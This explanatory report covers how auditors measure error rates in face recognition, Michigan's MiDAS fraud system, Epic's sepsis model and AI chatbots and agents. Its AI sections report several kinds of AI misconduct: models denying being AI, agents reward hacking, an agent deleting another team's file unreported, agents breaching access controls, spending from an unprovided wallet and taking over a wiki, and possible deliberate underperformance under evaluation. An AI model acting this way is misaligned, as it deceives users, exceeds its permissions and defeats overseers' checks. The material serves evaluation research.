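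Classifying a face as male or female is a different task from recognising whose face it is. The US standards agency NIST has tested face recognition for many years. In a verification test, the software compares two photographs and decides whether they show the same person. A false non-match (false negative) occurs when the software rejects two photographs of the same person, and a false match (false positive) occurs when it accepts photographs of two different people. The software gives each pair a similarity score, and the operator sets the minimum score for a match, called the threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches, so NIST fixes the false match rate at the same low level for every algorithm and compares the false non-match rates.

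The tests are free to developers. NIST keeps the photographs secret, treats each algorithm as a black box, and stresses that the results are not a certification. It updates its rankings as developers submit new software. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* describes one verification update in which the top performers were mostly the same as before, although a new algorithm from the company ROC had the fourth-lowest false non-match rate on mugshots.

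A false match rate of one in a million would be low for unlocking a phone but not for searching a police database. If the software compares one photograph with 12 million others at that rate, it will produce 12 false matches on average. Search systems therefore need stricter thresholds, and an auditor can't apply the error rate from a verification test to a search. NIST tests searches separately. In one such test, Idemia's software correctly matched 99.88% of 12 million faces in the mugshot category, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*.

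In 2019, NIST tested 189 face recognition algorithms on different demographic groups. For many of them, false match rates in verification were 10 to 100 times higher for Asian and African American faces than for white faces. NIST still publishes demographic results in *FRTE Demographics*, which lists each algorithm's lowest and highest false non-match rates by region of birth and the ratio between them. The ratio needs to be read together with the rates. An algorithm with rates of 5% and 10% has a lower ratio than one with rates of 0.1% and 1% (2 versus 10), but it makes more errors for both groups.

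NIST's results show how an algorithm performs on NIST's photographs. Its performance in a shop or police force also depends on the cameras, lighting, threshold and staff there. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States, as of March 2026, that followed a false match. In one case, police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking, although she was eight months pregnant and the suspect in the surveillance footage was not. A better algorithm or an officer who compared her with the footage might have prevented the arrest.

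### Chatbots that deny being AI

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, built a test called RealityTest to measure whether models admit to being an AI. It uses questions that people wrote and realistic scenarios. Metaxa's group had to compile an answer key before it could score chatbots on abortion law, but RealityTest doesn't need one because nobody disputes that the user is talking to an AI. In 2026 the institute tested 17 text models and 6 speech models, and classified each response as an admission of being an AI, an evasion or a claim to be human.

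When asked directly, text models admitted being AI in 8% to 92% of their responses, depending on the model, and speech models in 10% to 57%. These figures don't show how often the models lied, because the remaining responses include evasions as well as false claims. The wording of the question explained 26–37% of the variance in responses, while the choice of model explained 10–18%. A single instruction to conceal being AI brought admissions below 30% even in the best models.

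*Self-Transparency Failures in Expert-Persona LLMs* describes a related audit. The auditor told 16 models to play a role, such as a professional, and then asked how they had acquired their expertise. Some described medical school and surgical training that they could not have had. Each model answered four questions in each of six roles, with 50 repetitions of each combination, for a total of 19,200 responses across all models. But the 50 repetitions of each combination form a cluster, and each model faced only 24 combinations.

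### Agents that cheat

An agent can technically complete a task while defeating its purpose, for example by editing the tests its code is supposed to pass. Researchers call this reward hacking. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan began publishing cheating rates on its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test for cheating by AI agents that uses 11 simulated environments and runs each scenario variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a forbidden boundary, or reaching the goal in a way that undermines it. In one run, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

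| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so a difference of a few points between two models may be due to chance, but the gap between 4% and 63% can't be. The percentages also depend on the scenarios, each of which counts equally toward the average. Nobody knows how often agents meet situations like these in ordinary work, so a score of 62.8% doesn't mean that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats on 62.8% of its users' tasks.

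Other tests show that cheating rates depend heavily on the scenario. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports that simple changes to make its environments harder to exploit cut cheating by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 88%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. Models that almost never cheated on its standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. An auditor who uses only easy tasks may therefore miss cheating that would appear on harder ones.

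Gray Swan sells private safety evaluations to AI developers. Faisal reports that it pays for the public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but is also developing 12 more tests with Nvidia, whose models it rates. The tracker doesn't meet the strict definition of a third-party audit when the developer being rated is also a customer. Gray Swan publishes its results and describes its methods, but keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. Outsiders therefore can't check whether it labelled the runs correctly.

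### How auditors detect cheating

Deciding whether an agent cheated often means reading a long record of its actions. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems that were easy to cheat on and compared three detection methods with human review: running the finished code on hidden tests, checking for edits to the test files, and using a language model as a judge. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the hidden tests improved detection only slightly.

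*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants known loopholes in its tasks so that a program can detect whenever an agent uses one, with no need for a judge. The count is reliable for the planted loopholes, but the program may miss a different trick that an agent invents.

UK AISI and NIST both used an automated reader to search records of earlier evaluations for cheating. NIST had people confirm every case of successful cheating it reported, which removes false positives but not misses, so its counts are probably too low. UK AISI repeatedly adjusted its monitor to reduce false positives and tested it on known examples of cheating to estimate how many it missed. It described its results as lower bounds, but this is correct only if the monitor has fewer false positives than misses, which is hard to ensure when cheating is rare.

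### Correcting for an imperfect judge

If auditors know how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, they can correct the measured rate. Sensitivity is the share of true failures that the judge flags (the same quantity as recall). Specificity is the share of acceptable outputs that it passes, or one minus the false positive rate. The outputs it flags are a mixture of real failures and false alarms:

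observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97 flags 5% of a chatbot's answers. The true failure rate is (0.05 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.02/0.87, or about 2.3%. Out of 1,000 answers, about 23 are failures, and the judge catches 21 of them. It also flags 29 of the 977 acceptable answers, so more than half of its 50 flags are wrong.

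The auditor has to estimate sensitivity and specificity too, usually by comparing the judge with human labels, and this adds uncertainty. If *p* is the true rate, *q* the observed rate, *Se* the sensitivity and *Sp* the specificity, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

[Var(*q*) + *p*² Var(*Se*) + (1 − *p*)² Var(*Sp*)] / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)².

Suppose the judge scored 2,000 answers, and the auditor had tested it on 100 known failures and 300 acceptable answers. If sensitivity and specificity were known exactly, the 95% interval would run from 1.2% to 3.4%. Including the uncertainty in those two estimates widens the interval to 0% to 4.7%. Having the judge score a million more answers would barely help, because most of the uncertainty comes from specificity. Specificity matters more when failures are rare because the (1 − *p*)² multiplying Var(*Sp*) is close to one, while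 the *p*² multiplying Var(*Se*) is tiny. Testing the judge on 3,000 acceptable answers instead of 300 would narrow the interval to about 1.0% to 3.6%.

A small error in the assumed specificity matters just as much. The estimated failure rate is 4.5% if the true specificity is 0.99 but zero if it is 0.95, because all the flags could then be false alarms.

The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same in the audit as in the auditor's test. This may be wrong if the test used obvious failures and the audited system produces subtle ones, or if the judge grades one company's models more accurately than another's. Auditors should therefore test the judge on outputs from the system they are auditing, and publish its sensitivity and specificity. Many report only one measure of agreement, as in the audit of expert roles, which gives a kappa of 0.908 between the judge and human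 labels. Kappa measures how much two sets of labels agree beyond what chance would produce, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. A high kappa is reassuring, but readers can't calculate sensitivity and specificity from it, so they can't correct the audit's result.

### Combining human and machine labels

An auditor who can afford some human labels has another option, prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). The judge labels all the outputs, people label a small random sample of them, and the auditor uses the sample to measure how far the judge is off. With *N* machine labels *f* and *n* human labels *y*, the estimate is

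(1/*N*) Σ *fᵢ* + (1/*n*) Σ (*yⱼ* − *fⱼ*).

Suppose the same judge flags 5% of 50,000 answers, and people check a random 1,000. In a typical sample, the judge wrongly flags 29 answers and misses 2 failures, so it overcounts by 27, or 2.7 percentage points. Subtracting this from 5% gives an estimated failure rate of 2.3%. The auditor doesn't have to assume anything about the judge's accuracy, because a bad judge makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as the human sample is random and the human labels are right.

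With a bad enough judge, the method is less precise than using the human labels alone. Its variance is roughly Var(*f*)/*N* + Var(*y* − *f*)/*n*, so it can be more precise only if the judge's mistakes vary less than the labels. In this example they don't, because the judge makes more mistakes than the chatbot. The 1,000 human labels alone give a margin of error of about 0.9 points, and adding the judge raises it to 1.1. A later version of the method multiplies the machine labels by a weight between zero and one. The best weight here is about 0.4, which lowers the margin to 0.7 points, the same as about 1,500 human labels would give alone.

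Machine judges save much more human labeling when failures are common. If a system fails 30% of the time and the judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 95%, 1,000 human labels combined with 50,000 machine labels give an estimate as precise as about 3,900 human labels alone would. Machine judges therefore save the least work on rare failures, which take many tests to measure.

### Mistakes in the answer key

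Human labels can also be wrong. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) examined ten widely used test sets and estimated that, on average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong.

Errors in the answer key were tolerable when systems got a fifth of the answers wrong, but they matter much more for accurate systems. If 3.3% of the key is wrong, a perfect system will appear to have an error rate of 3.3%. A system with a true error rate of 1% will measure about 4.3%, and one with a true rate of 0.5% will measure about 3.8%, so halving the true error rate barely changes the measured one. If a system's measured accuracy is above 96.7%, it must be reproducing some of the key's mistakes, perhaps because they were in its training data.

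### Answers seen in advance

Language models learn from much of the public internet, which includes many test questions and their answers. To measure how much this contamination inflated scores, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, commissioned new problems in the style of a popular mathematics test. Some models scored several points lower on the new problems, a sign that they had partly memorised the old ones. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Some public scores are therefore still informative, but a reader can't tell from a score alone whether contamination raised it.

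Agents can also find the answers during the test. NIST calls this "solution contamination" and cites SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents fix bugs in real software. Some agents obtained information that would not have been available when the bug was new. Removing test questions from the training data doesn't prevent this. The auditor has to restrict what the agent can access and then check the records, and NIST has called for evaluators to develop shared methods for doing so.

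### Whether a benchmark measures what its name suggests

Even a test with a perfect answer key and no contamination can lack validity. An arithmetic word problem also tests reading, so a wrong answer could come from weakness in either skill. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review of 445 language model benchmarks by 29 experts. Many of the benchmarks set out to measure loosely defined or disputed abilities, and only 16% used statistical tests to compare models. The paper recommends that designers define the ability first, show how the tasks represent it, and analyse errors to see whether something other than a lack of that ability caused them.

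Test cases can also differ from real ones. UK AISI found that only 31% of people asked directly in scenarios where it was unclear whether the other party was an AI, and that their questions varied much more than those a language model writes. The wording affected the answers more than the choice of model did, so an auditor who generates a few hundred similar questions could get both the models' error rates and their ranking wrong.

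Tests built to provoke failures can also make comparisons between models misleading. Anthropic warns readers about the failure frequencies from its own audits because its researchers searched for scenarios that produced interesting failures and adjusted the details to the models they were working with. Another model may have a lower rate only because nobody searched as hard for scenarios that make it fail.

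### Models that notice who is asking

Auditors usually invent the people in their tests, and models may treat invented people differently from real ones. In *User awareness in frontier models*, which the research organisation Transluce published in August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude models the names, email addresses and occupations of 280 users. The users were divided equally among well-known people in AI, invented employees of the same organisations as the first group, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. The models then predicted their own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimated their chance of solving hard problems, graded answers and responded to possibly harmful requests. The user's identity was irrelevant to all of these tasks.

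The average effects were small. With well-known AI figures, the models were 1.4 percentage points less confident in their predictions about themselves and 1.5 points less confident of solving the problems, and they gave grades 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. Refusal rates were about the same. But some individuals had much larger effects. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, confidence in the predictions fell by 5 percentage points, and the models treated her borderline requests as suspicious 7.3 percentage points less often than average. With the linguist Emily Bender, they did so 14 percentage points more often than average.

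When Zhong and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on 24 models from six families, Askell's name lowered this confidence in 22 of them, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. The effect would be hard to catch by reading the models' reasoning. In the main experiment, the user's identity came up in the reasoning in less than 1% of trials, and the possibility of a test in 1.5%.

A shift of one or two points won't change the conclusions of most audits, and it is smaller than the sampling error of a test with a few hundred cases. But the larger individual shifts show that behaviour can depend on a detail most auditors would consider irrelevant, so a test that uses only invented users can't rule out that the model behaves differently towards particular real ones. Zhong and colleagues found nothing obviously harmful, but they worry that a future model could use the same ability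 to perform worse on purpose when an evaluator is present.

### Secret tests and realistic ones

The usual remedy for contamination is to keep the questions secret, as NIST and Gray Swan do. But an auditor who tests a model through its developer's service has to send the questions to the developer, who could record them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a trial of a method meant to prevent this. In August 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unused questions from a safety test. After the hardware confirmed that it was running code both sides had approved, the encrypted questions and model weights entered a sealed computing environment. Google did not see the questions during the test, AVERI never saw the weights, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. The trial involved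 one small and fairly old model, so it shows that the method is possible but not that it would be practical for every release.

Keeping a test secret makes mistakes in its answer key harder to find. Northcutt and colleagues could check ten test sets only because those sets were public. An auditor could reduce this problem by publishing a random part of the test after each round and replacing it with new questions, but would then have to write new questions continually.

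There is less agreement about how closely a test should follow real use. The results from UK AISI and Transluce favour realistic inputs, meaning questions that people actually ask and users who could exist. A random sample of real conversations would be better for estimating how often users encounter a failure, but usually only the developer has those conversations, they contain private information, and they come without an answer key. IBM ran into a similar privacy problem after *Gender Shades*, when it built a more diverse set of faces from photographs on Flickr, whose users had never agreed to be in a face recognition dataset.

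A representative sample also contains very few of the cases that some auditors care about most. At IJB-A's proportions, Buolamwini and Gebru would have needed about 6,200 faces to include as many darker-skinned women as they had in their balanced set of 1,270. That set was better for measuring each group's error rate, just as Anthropic's invented scenarios are better for discovering that a failure is possible. An auditor who wants both enough rare cases and a representative overall error rate can use stratified sampling. The developer then needs to disclose only how common each kind of case is, and can keep the conversations private.

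## Error rates from the records of systems in use

Auditors can also measure error in decisions that a system has already made about real people. The records contain the real mix of cases, so the auditor doesn't have to guess how common each kind is. But nobody recorded the correct answers in advance, and for some decisions they never become known.

### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using a program called MiDAS to detect and punish benefit fraud. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (2020), the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", since it followed fixed rules known as logic trees. Auditors face the same problems with a program that has learned its rules from data.

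When a claimant's benefits didn't fit the wages employers had reported, MiDAS sent a questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to answer online or 14 by post, and the program treated anyone who missed the deadline as having committed deliberate fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if the claimant also said the mistake was unintentional. The program had no means of assessing intent. After a fraud finding, it demanded repayment plus a penalty of two to four times the amount, and intercepted the tax refunds of people who didn't pay.

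Some of the discrepancies came from the program's own arithmetic. According to another ruling in the same litigation, *Cahoo v. SAS Inst.*, MiDAS spread a claimant's pay for a quarter evenly over all 13 weeks. If someone earned $6,500 in six weeks and then lost the job, the formula assigned $500 to every week, including the seven in which the person had earned nothing and could properly claim benefits.

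The agency turned off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015 and re-examined its findings in stages. MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the state first reviewed 22,427 of them and concluded that 20,965 were not fraud. After Michigan Public, in *State review* (2016), and other outlets reported this result, the agency reviewed the rest. It published interim figures in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) and final figures in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

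| Review | Cases | Findings reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Fully automated | 22,427 | 93% |
| May 2017, interim | Some staff involvement | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| August 2017, final | Fully automated | 40,195 | 85% |
| August 2017, final | Referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The Small Business Association of Michigan's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* reports that the agency overturned a total of 43,928 of 62,784 findings, or 70%. The final review excluded 4,955 findings that claimants had already appealed.

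The well-known 93% is the share of fraud findings that were wrong (one minus the positive predictive value), not the share of claimants MiDAS misjudged. The reviews covered only people the system had accused, so they can't give a false positive rate or show how many frauds it missed. The first 22,427 cases were also not typical. If they were all among the 40,195 automated cases in the final review, the agency reversed only about 74% of the others.

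The figures also depend on what counts as an error. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended fraud. An auditor who counted only mistaken findings of overpayment as errors would have found far fewer. In the interim review, 72% of the reversals involved averaging wages, a practice that the US Department of Labor had since disallowed. The agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied a week-by-week breakdown, which many employers didn't do. These reversals mean that the agency couldn't prove fraud, and some of the claimants may still have committed it.

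The error rates in the last two rows of the table, 85% without human review and 44% with it, don't show how much the review helped, because the agency didn't choose at random which cases went to an investigator. Those cases may have had stronger evidence from the start. The staff also applied the same logic trees as the program. The division between automated and human decisions is itself doubtful. An agency witness testified that an examiner had made the fraud findings against one claimant, Kristen Mendyk, but in the log, the word "batch", which marked automatic steps, appeared beside stage changes that took a few seconds and happened between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

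### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients are more likely to survive if treatment starts early. Epic Systems, the largest US vendor of electronic health records, sells a model that repeatedly scores each hospital patient's risk of developing sepsis. Epic built the first version from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

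Researchers at the University of Michigan checked Epic's sepsis prediction model against their own hospital's records from 2018 and 2019. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) covers 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospitalizations, 7% of which involved sepsis. The area under the curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, was 0.63. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Epic's fact sheet gave 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review.

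According to a summary of the findings in Mind Matters (2021), the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis at the alert threshold the researchers used, and 88% of the patients it flagged didn't have sepsis. Its sensitivity was therefore 33% and its positive predictive value 12%. At these rates, in 1,000 hospitalizations with 70 cases of sepsis, it would detect about 23 cases, miss about 47 and raise about 170 false alarms.

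Part of the gap arose because Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, while the Michigan team used a clinical definition. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the team said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that billing codes were too imprecise to be useful to doctors. Epic objected that the researchers had defined sepsis differently from the model, hadn't calibrated the model for their own patients, and had ignored two published studies of its performance, as The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* reports.

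The area under the curve depends on how the model ranks patients, and rescaling the scores or moving the alert threshold leaves that ranking unchanged. If calibration means only those adjustments, it can't explain the low area. Retraining the model on local data could improve the ranking, and Epic later made such retraining possible.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that validations of the first version at other hospitals found areas under the curve from 0.47 to 0.83. A study of nine hospitals, with more than 800,000 patient encounters in total, found that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

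An early-warning model also has to flag patients before their doctors suspect the illness. One of the model's inputs was whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics, so it could raise a patient's score because the doctor already suspected an infection. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than chance when researchers used only data from before patients received treatment or tests. *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes another comparison, in which the model missed more cases and gave later warnings than two standard clinical scoring tools.

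In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals train on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. They set the alert threshold at each health system so that the model caught 60% of the cases it had a chance to predict.

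| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Area under the curve | Positive predictive value | Sepsis cases with no usable score | Share of all sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 13% | 30% | 42% |
| Oregon | 7.1% | 0.85 | 26% | 15% | 51% |
| Emory | 3.7% | 0.90 | 25% | 10% | 54% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 20% | 20% | 48% |

The second version beat the first at every site. The first version's positive predictive value at the same sensitivity was only 7% to 14%. This time the results also agreed with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. But on Epic's advice, the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis within an hour of being seen and before a basic blood test came back, because the model's scores are unreliable at that stage. The last column of the table counts these patients as missed, as they would be in practice. The table also shows the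 effect of the base rate. MetroHealth has the best area under the curve but a lower positive predictive value than Oregon, where sepsis is about three times as common.

The error rate also depends on the unit of analysis. Over a whole hospital stay, staff had to check four to eight alerts for each real case of sepsis. If an alert counts as correct only when sepsis begins within 12 hours, they had to check 21 to 35. A hospital needs the first figure if it uses alerts to decide whether to put a patient on a watchlist, and the second if it sends a nurse immediately after every alert.

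Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, scored the second version against three standard definitions in 198,494 hospital visits. The number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 and the area under the curve from 0.85 to 0.94. This gives some support to Epic's complaint about definitions, although the difference of 0.09 is smaller than the gap of 0.13 to 0.20 found in 2021. The mix of patients had a larger effect. With the definition used to train the model, the area was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted to the hospital from the emergency department. In about two-thirds of the visits, the patient left the emergency department without being admitted, and a model can score well overall by ranking those patients below the seriously ill ones.

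### Outcomes that nobody sees

Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered cultures and antibiotics. Cases that no doctor recognised are missing from the total, so the model's true sensitivity could be lower than 60%. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, which arises whenever an earlier decision determines which outcomes the auditor can observe.

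Lending is the standard example of a system whose records show only some of its errors. Suppose a lender approves 7,000 of 10,000 applicants and 350 of them default, so 5% of its approvals were wrong. The lender has no repayment records for the 3,000 applicants it refused, so anywhere from 0 to 3,000 of those refusals could be wrong. The overall error rate could therefore be as low as 3.5% or as high as 33.5%, and more records of the same kind wouldn't narrow that range. Court records used to test criminal risk scores such as COMPAS have a similar gap, because a defendant in jail has little opportunity to reoffend.

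The most reliable remedy is to approve some of the refused applicants at random. If the lender approves 300 of the 3,000 and 60 default, it can estimate that 80% of the refused group would have repaid, or about 2,400 people, with a 95% interval of roughly 2,250 to 2,520. The estimate assumes that the lender chooses at random and offers its usual terms. The lender also loses money on the 60 defaults, and in other settings the harm would be unacceptable. A hospital could not withhold treatment at random to see who gets worse, for example, though it could run extra tests on a random sample of patients with low scores.

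Auditors can sometimes use differences between human decision-makers instead of the experiment. Suppose that applications go to loan officers at random. For every 10,000 applications, the strict officers approve 7,000, with 350 defaults, and the lenient ones approve 9,000, with 630. The extra 2,000 loans account for 280 defaults, so 1,720 of those applicants repay. The strict officers therefore wrongly refuse between 1,720 and 2,720 applicants, since nobody knows how many of the 1,000 that even the lenient officers refuse would have repaid. The calculation works only if both groups of officers receive similar applicants and the lenient officers approve everyone the strict ones would have approved. The second condition fails if the officers disagree about what makes a good borrower.

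An auditor who can't use either method can still report bounds. If refused applicants would default at least as often as approved ones, which is plausible when the lender has any skill, at least 150 of the 3,000 would have defaulted, so at most 2,850 refusals were wrong. That range is still very wide, but it doesn't overstate what the records show. Lenders can also predict the missing outcomes from approved applicants with similar files. The prediction will be too optimistic if loan officers refused people for good reasons they didn't record.

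### Re-reviewing past decisions

In Michigan the evidence about the unreviewed cases still existed, so the agency could examine it. The agency had to check all 62,784 findings to give each person a remedy, but a random sample of 400 would have been enough to estimate the overall reversal rate to within about 4.5 percentage points. A sample of 50 in the first month would have been enough to reveal a serious problem. If 43 of the 50 had been wrong, the 95% interval for the error rate would have run from 74% to 93%.

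The sample should also include people the system did not flag, because missed cases can be found only among them. Stratified sampling works here too, but if missed cases are rare, estimating their number with any precision still takes thousands of files.

Re-reviewers can make the same mistakes as the system, especially if they see its answer first. If 85% of a system's findings are wrong but reviewers defer to it in a fifth of those cases, they will report an error rate of 68%. CSG, a consulting firm that worked on MiDAS, gave Michigan's agency advice that could have encouraged this kind of deference. It proposed that examiners review the program's recommended decisions but get a manager's approval if they disagreed. It also recommended changing a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination".

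An auditor can reduce reviewers' bias toward the original decision by removing that decision from the file. To measure the bias, the auditor can give the same cases to two groups of reviewers and show only one group the system's decision. Reviewers may also be biased against the original decision. By 2017, Michigan's reviewers were working amid a public scandal and under new leadership, and may have reversed borderline findings that they would otherwise have upheld.

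### How error rates change over time

An error rate describes the period in which the auditor measured it. It can later rise or fall because new kinds of people arrive, an employer or hospital changes how it records data, or the standard of correctness changes. When the Department of Labor disallowed wage averaging, thousands of Michigan's old findings became errors, although the program's past decisions had not changed.

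Small regular checks tend to miss slow drift. If a system's error rate rises from 5% to 8%, a monthly review of 100 random cases will usually not show it, because chance alone often moves the monthly figure by two or three points. Comparing one full year of such reviews with the next probably would. Dutta and colleagues calculated the sepsis model's accuracy for each week between March and August 2024 and found no drift. The study had about 240 sepsis cases a week, enough to detect a sharp drop in accuracy, but it might not reveal a gradual decline, and it lasted less than six months.

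A system can also change the outcomes that auditors use to judge it. If a sepsis alert prompts a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, the patient may then meet the clinical definition of sepsis, so that a false alarm looks correct. If early treatment prevents sepsis, a correct alert will look like a false alarm. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that alerts may have inflated the accuracy they measured. They think a large effect is unlikely, because sepsis rates stayed the same after the new version was introduced and the old version had already been sending alerts.

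Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by running the model silently, so that doctors never saw its scores. A silent run is often the best way to measure a new system's errors in real conditions, but it is possible only before people start to rely on the system. Wong and colleagues wanted to test both versions silently but couldn't because the hospitals were already using the alerts to care for patients.

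### Why incident counts are not error rates

OpenAI began publishing cases of misbehavior by its models after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) puts the total at 19 by 16 October. In one, a model bypassed the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, a model paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it.

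Calculating an error rate from the 19 cases requires a denominator, the number of occasions on which a model could have misbehaved. The rate would be 1 in 1,000 if the cases came from 19,000 runs, but 1 in 100 million if they came from 1.9 billion. The relevant runs also include internal training and evaluation, so even with a denominator, the rate might be a poor estimate of how often the agents that customers use misbehave.

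The number of recorded cases also depends on who looks for them. Most of the 19 cases took place in May or June, and OpenAI found or disclosed them only months later. Outside researchers exposed another episode in September, when they found roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki where OpenAI's agents had been writing. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed this episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that the company said the field had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. Later that month, OpenAI published its own rules in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*.

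OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all of its reinforcement learning (training by reward) and evaluation traffic, so the number of reported cases could rise even if its models misbehave less often. Similarly, a developer that reports no cases may have safer models than OpenAI, or it may not be monitoring for misbehavior.

Another problem with public databases of AI incidents is that one entry can cover any amount of harm. A single entry on MiDAS in the AI Incident Database concerns 20,000 to 40,000 people wrongly accused of fraud, while another entry might involve one person. Wei and Heim list design choices that differ between reporting systems, such as who submits reports, whether near misses count and whether anyone enforces the duty to report. Changing any of these can change the count even if the AI systems stay the same.

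Incident reports are good evidence that a failure is possible, and they can suggest what to test next. To measure a rate, an auditor needs a record of all runs and has to apply the same check to a random sample of them. OpenAI has described a method that could serve as this check, in which a model reads real conversations and looks for signs in the user's reactions that the assistant failed to help, including failures the user didn't notice. OpenAI argues that some problems appear only across the full range of real use. The auditor would still have to correct for the errors of the model that reads the conversations, as with any other judge.

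### Where field records and controlled tests disagree

Epic's figures for its first sepsis model were much better than the results in hospitals, but hospital results confirmed its figures for the second version. One likely reason is that Epic corrected several differences between its own test and real use. It dropped its earlier approach to defining sepsis and let each hospital train the model on its own patients. *Transforming sepsis management* (2025), a review of AI tools for sepsis, similarly explains that tools are often less accurate in practice than in research because patients, treatment practices and data quality differ between hospitals.

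Field results are sometimes better than test results. At Emory and MetroHealth, the second version's area under the curve was higher than any of Epic's own figures, probably because more of their sepsis cases were already developing when patients arrived and were easier to predict. Comparing a field record with a controlled test is therefore informative only if the auditor first matches the definition of error, the kinds of patients and the moment of prediction. Any gap that remains may be due to the way people use the system.

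MiDAS is an extreme case because an ordinary software test might have found nothing wrong. A tester who checked its decisions against the agency's logic trees would have treated the rules as ground truth, and the program could have passed every test while most of its fraud findings were wrong. Reviewers found the errors only when they checked whether the claimants had committed fraud. Diakopoulos similarly notes that in audits of social media feeds, data donated by real users are better evidence of what people experience than data from simulated users. He also notes that auditors have to test for some rare or high-risk failures before a system goes into use, since waiting for them to appear in the records would mean letting people get hurt.

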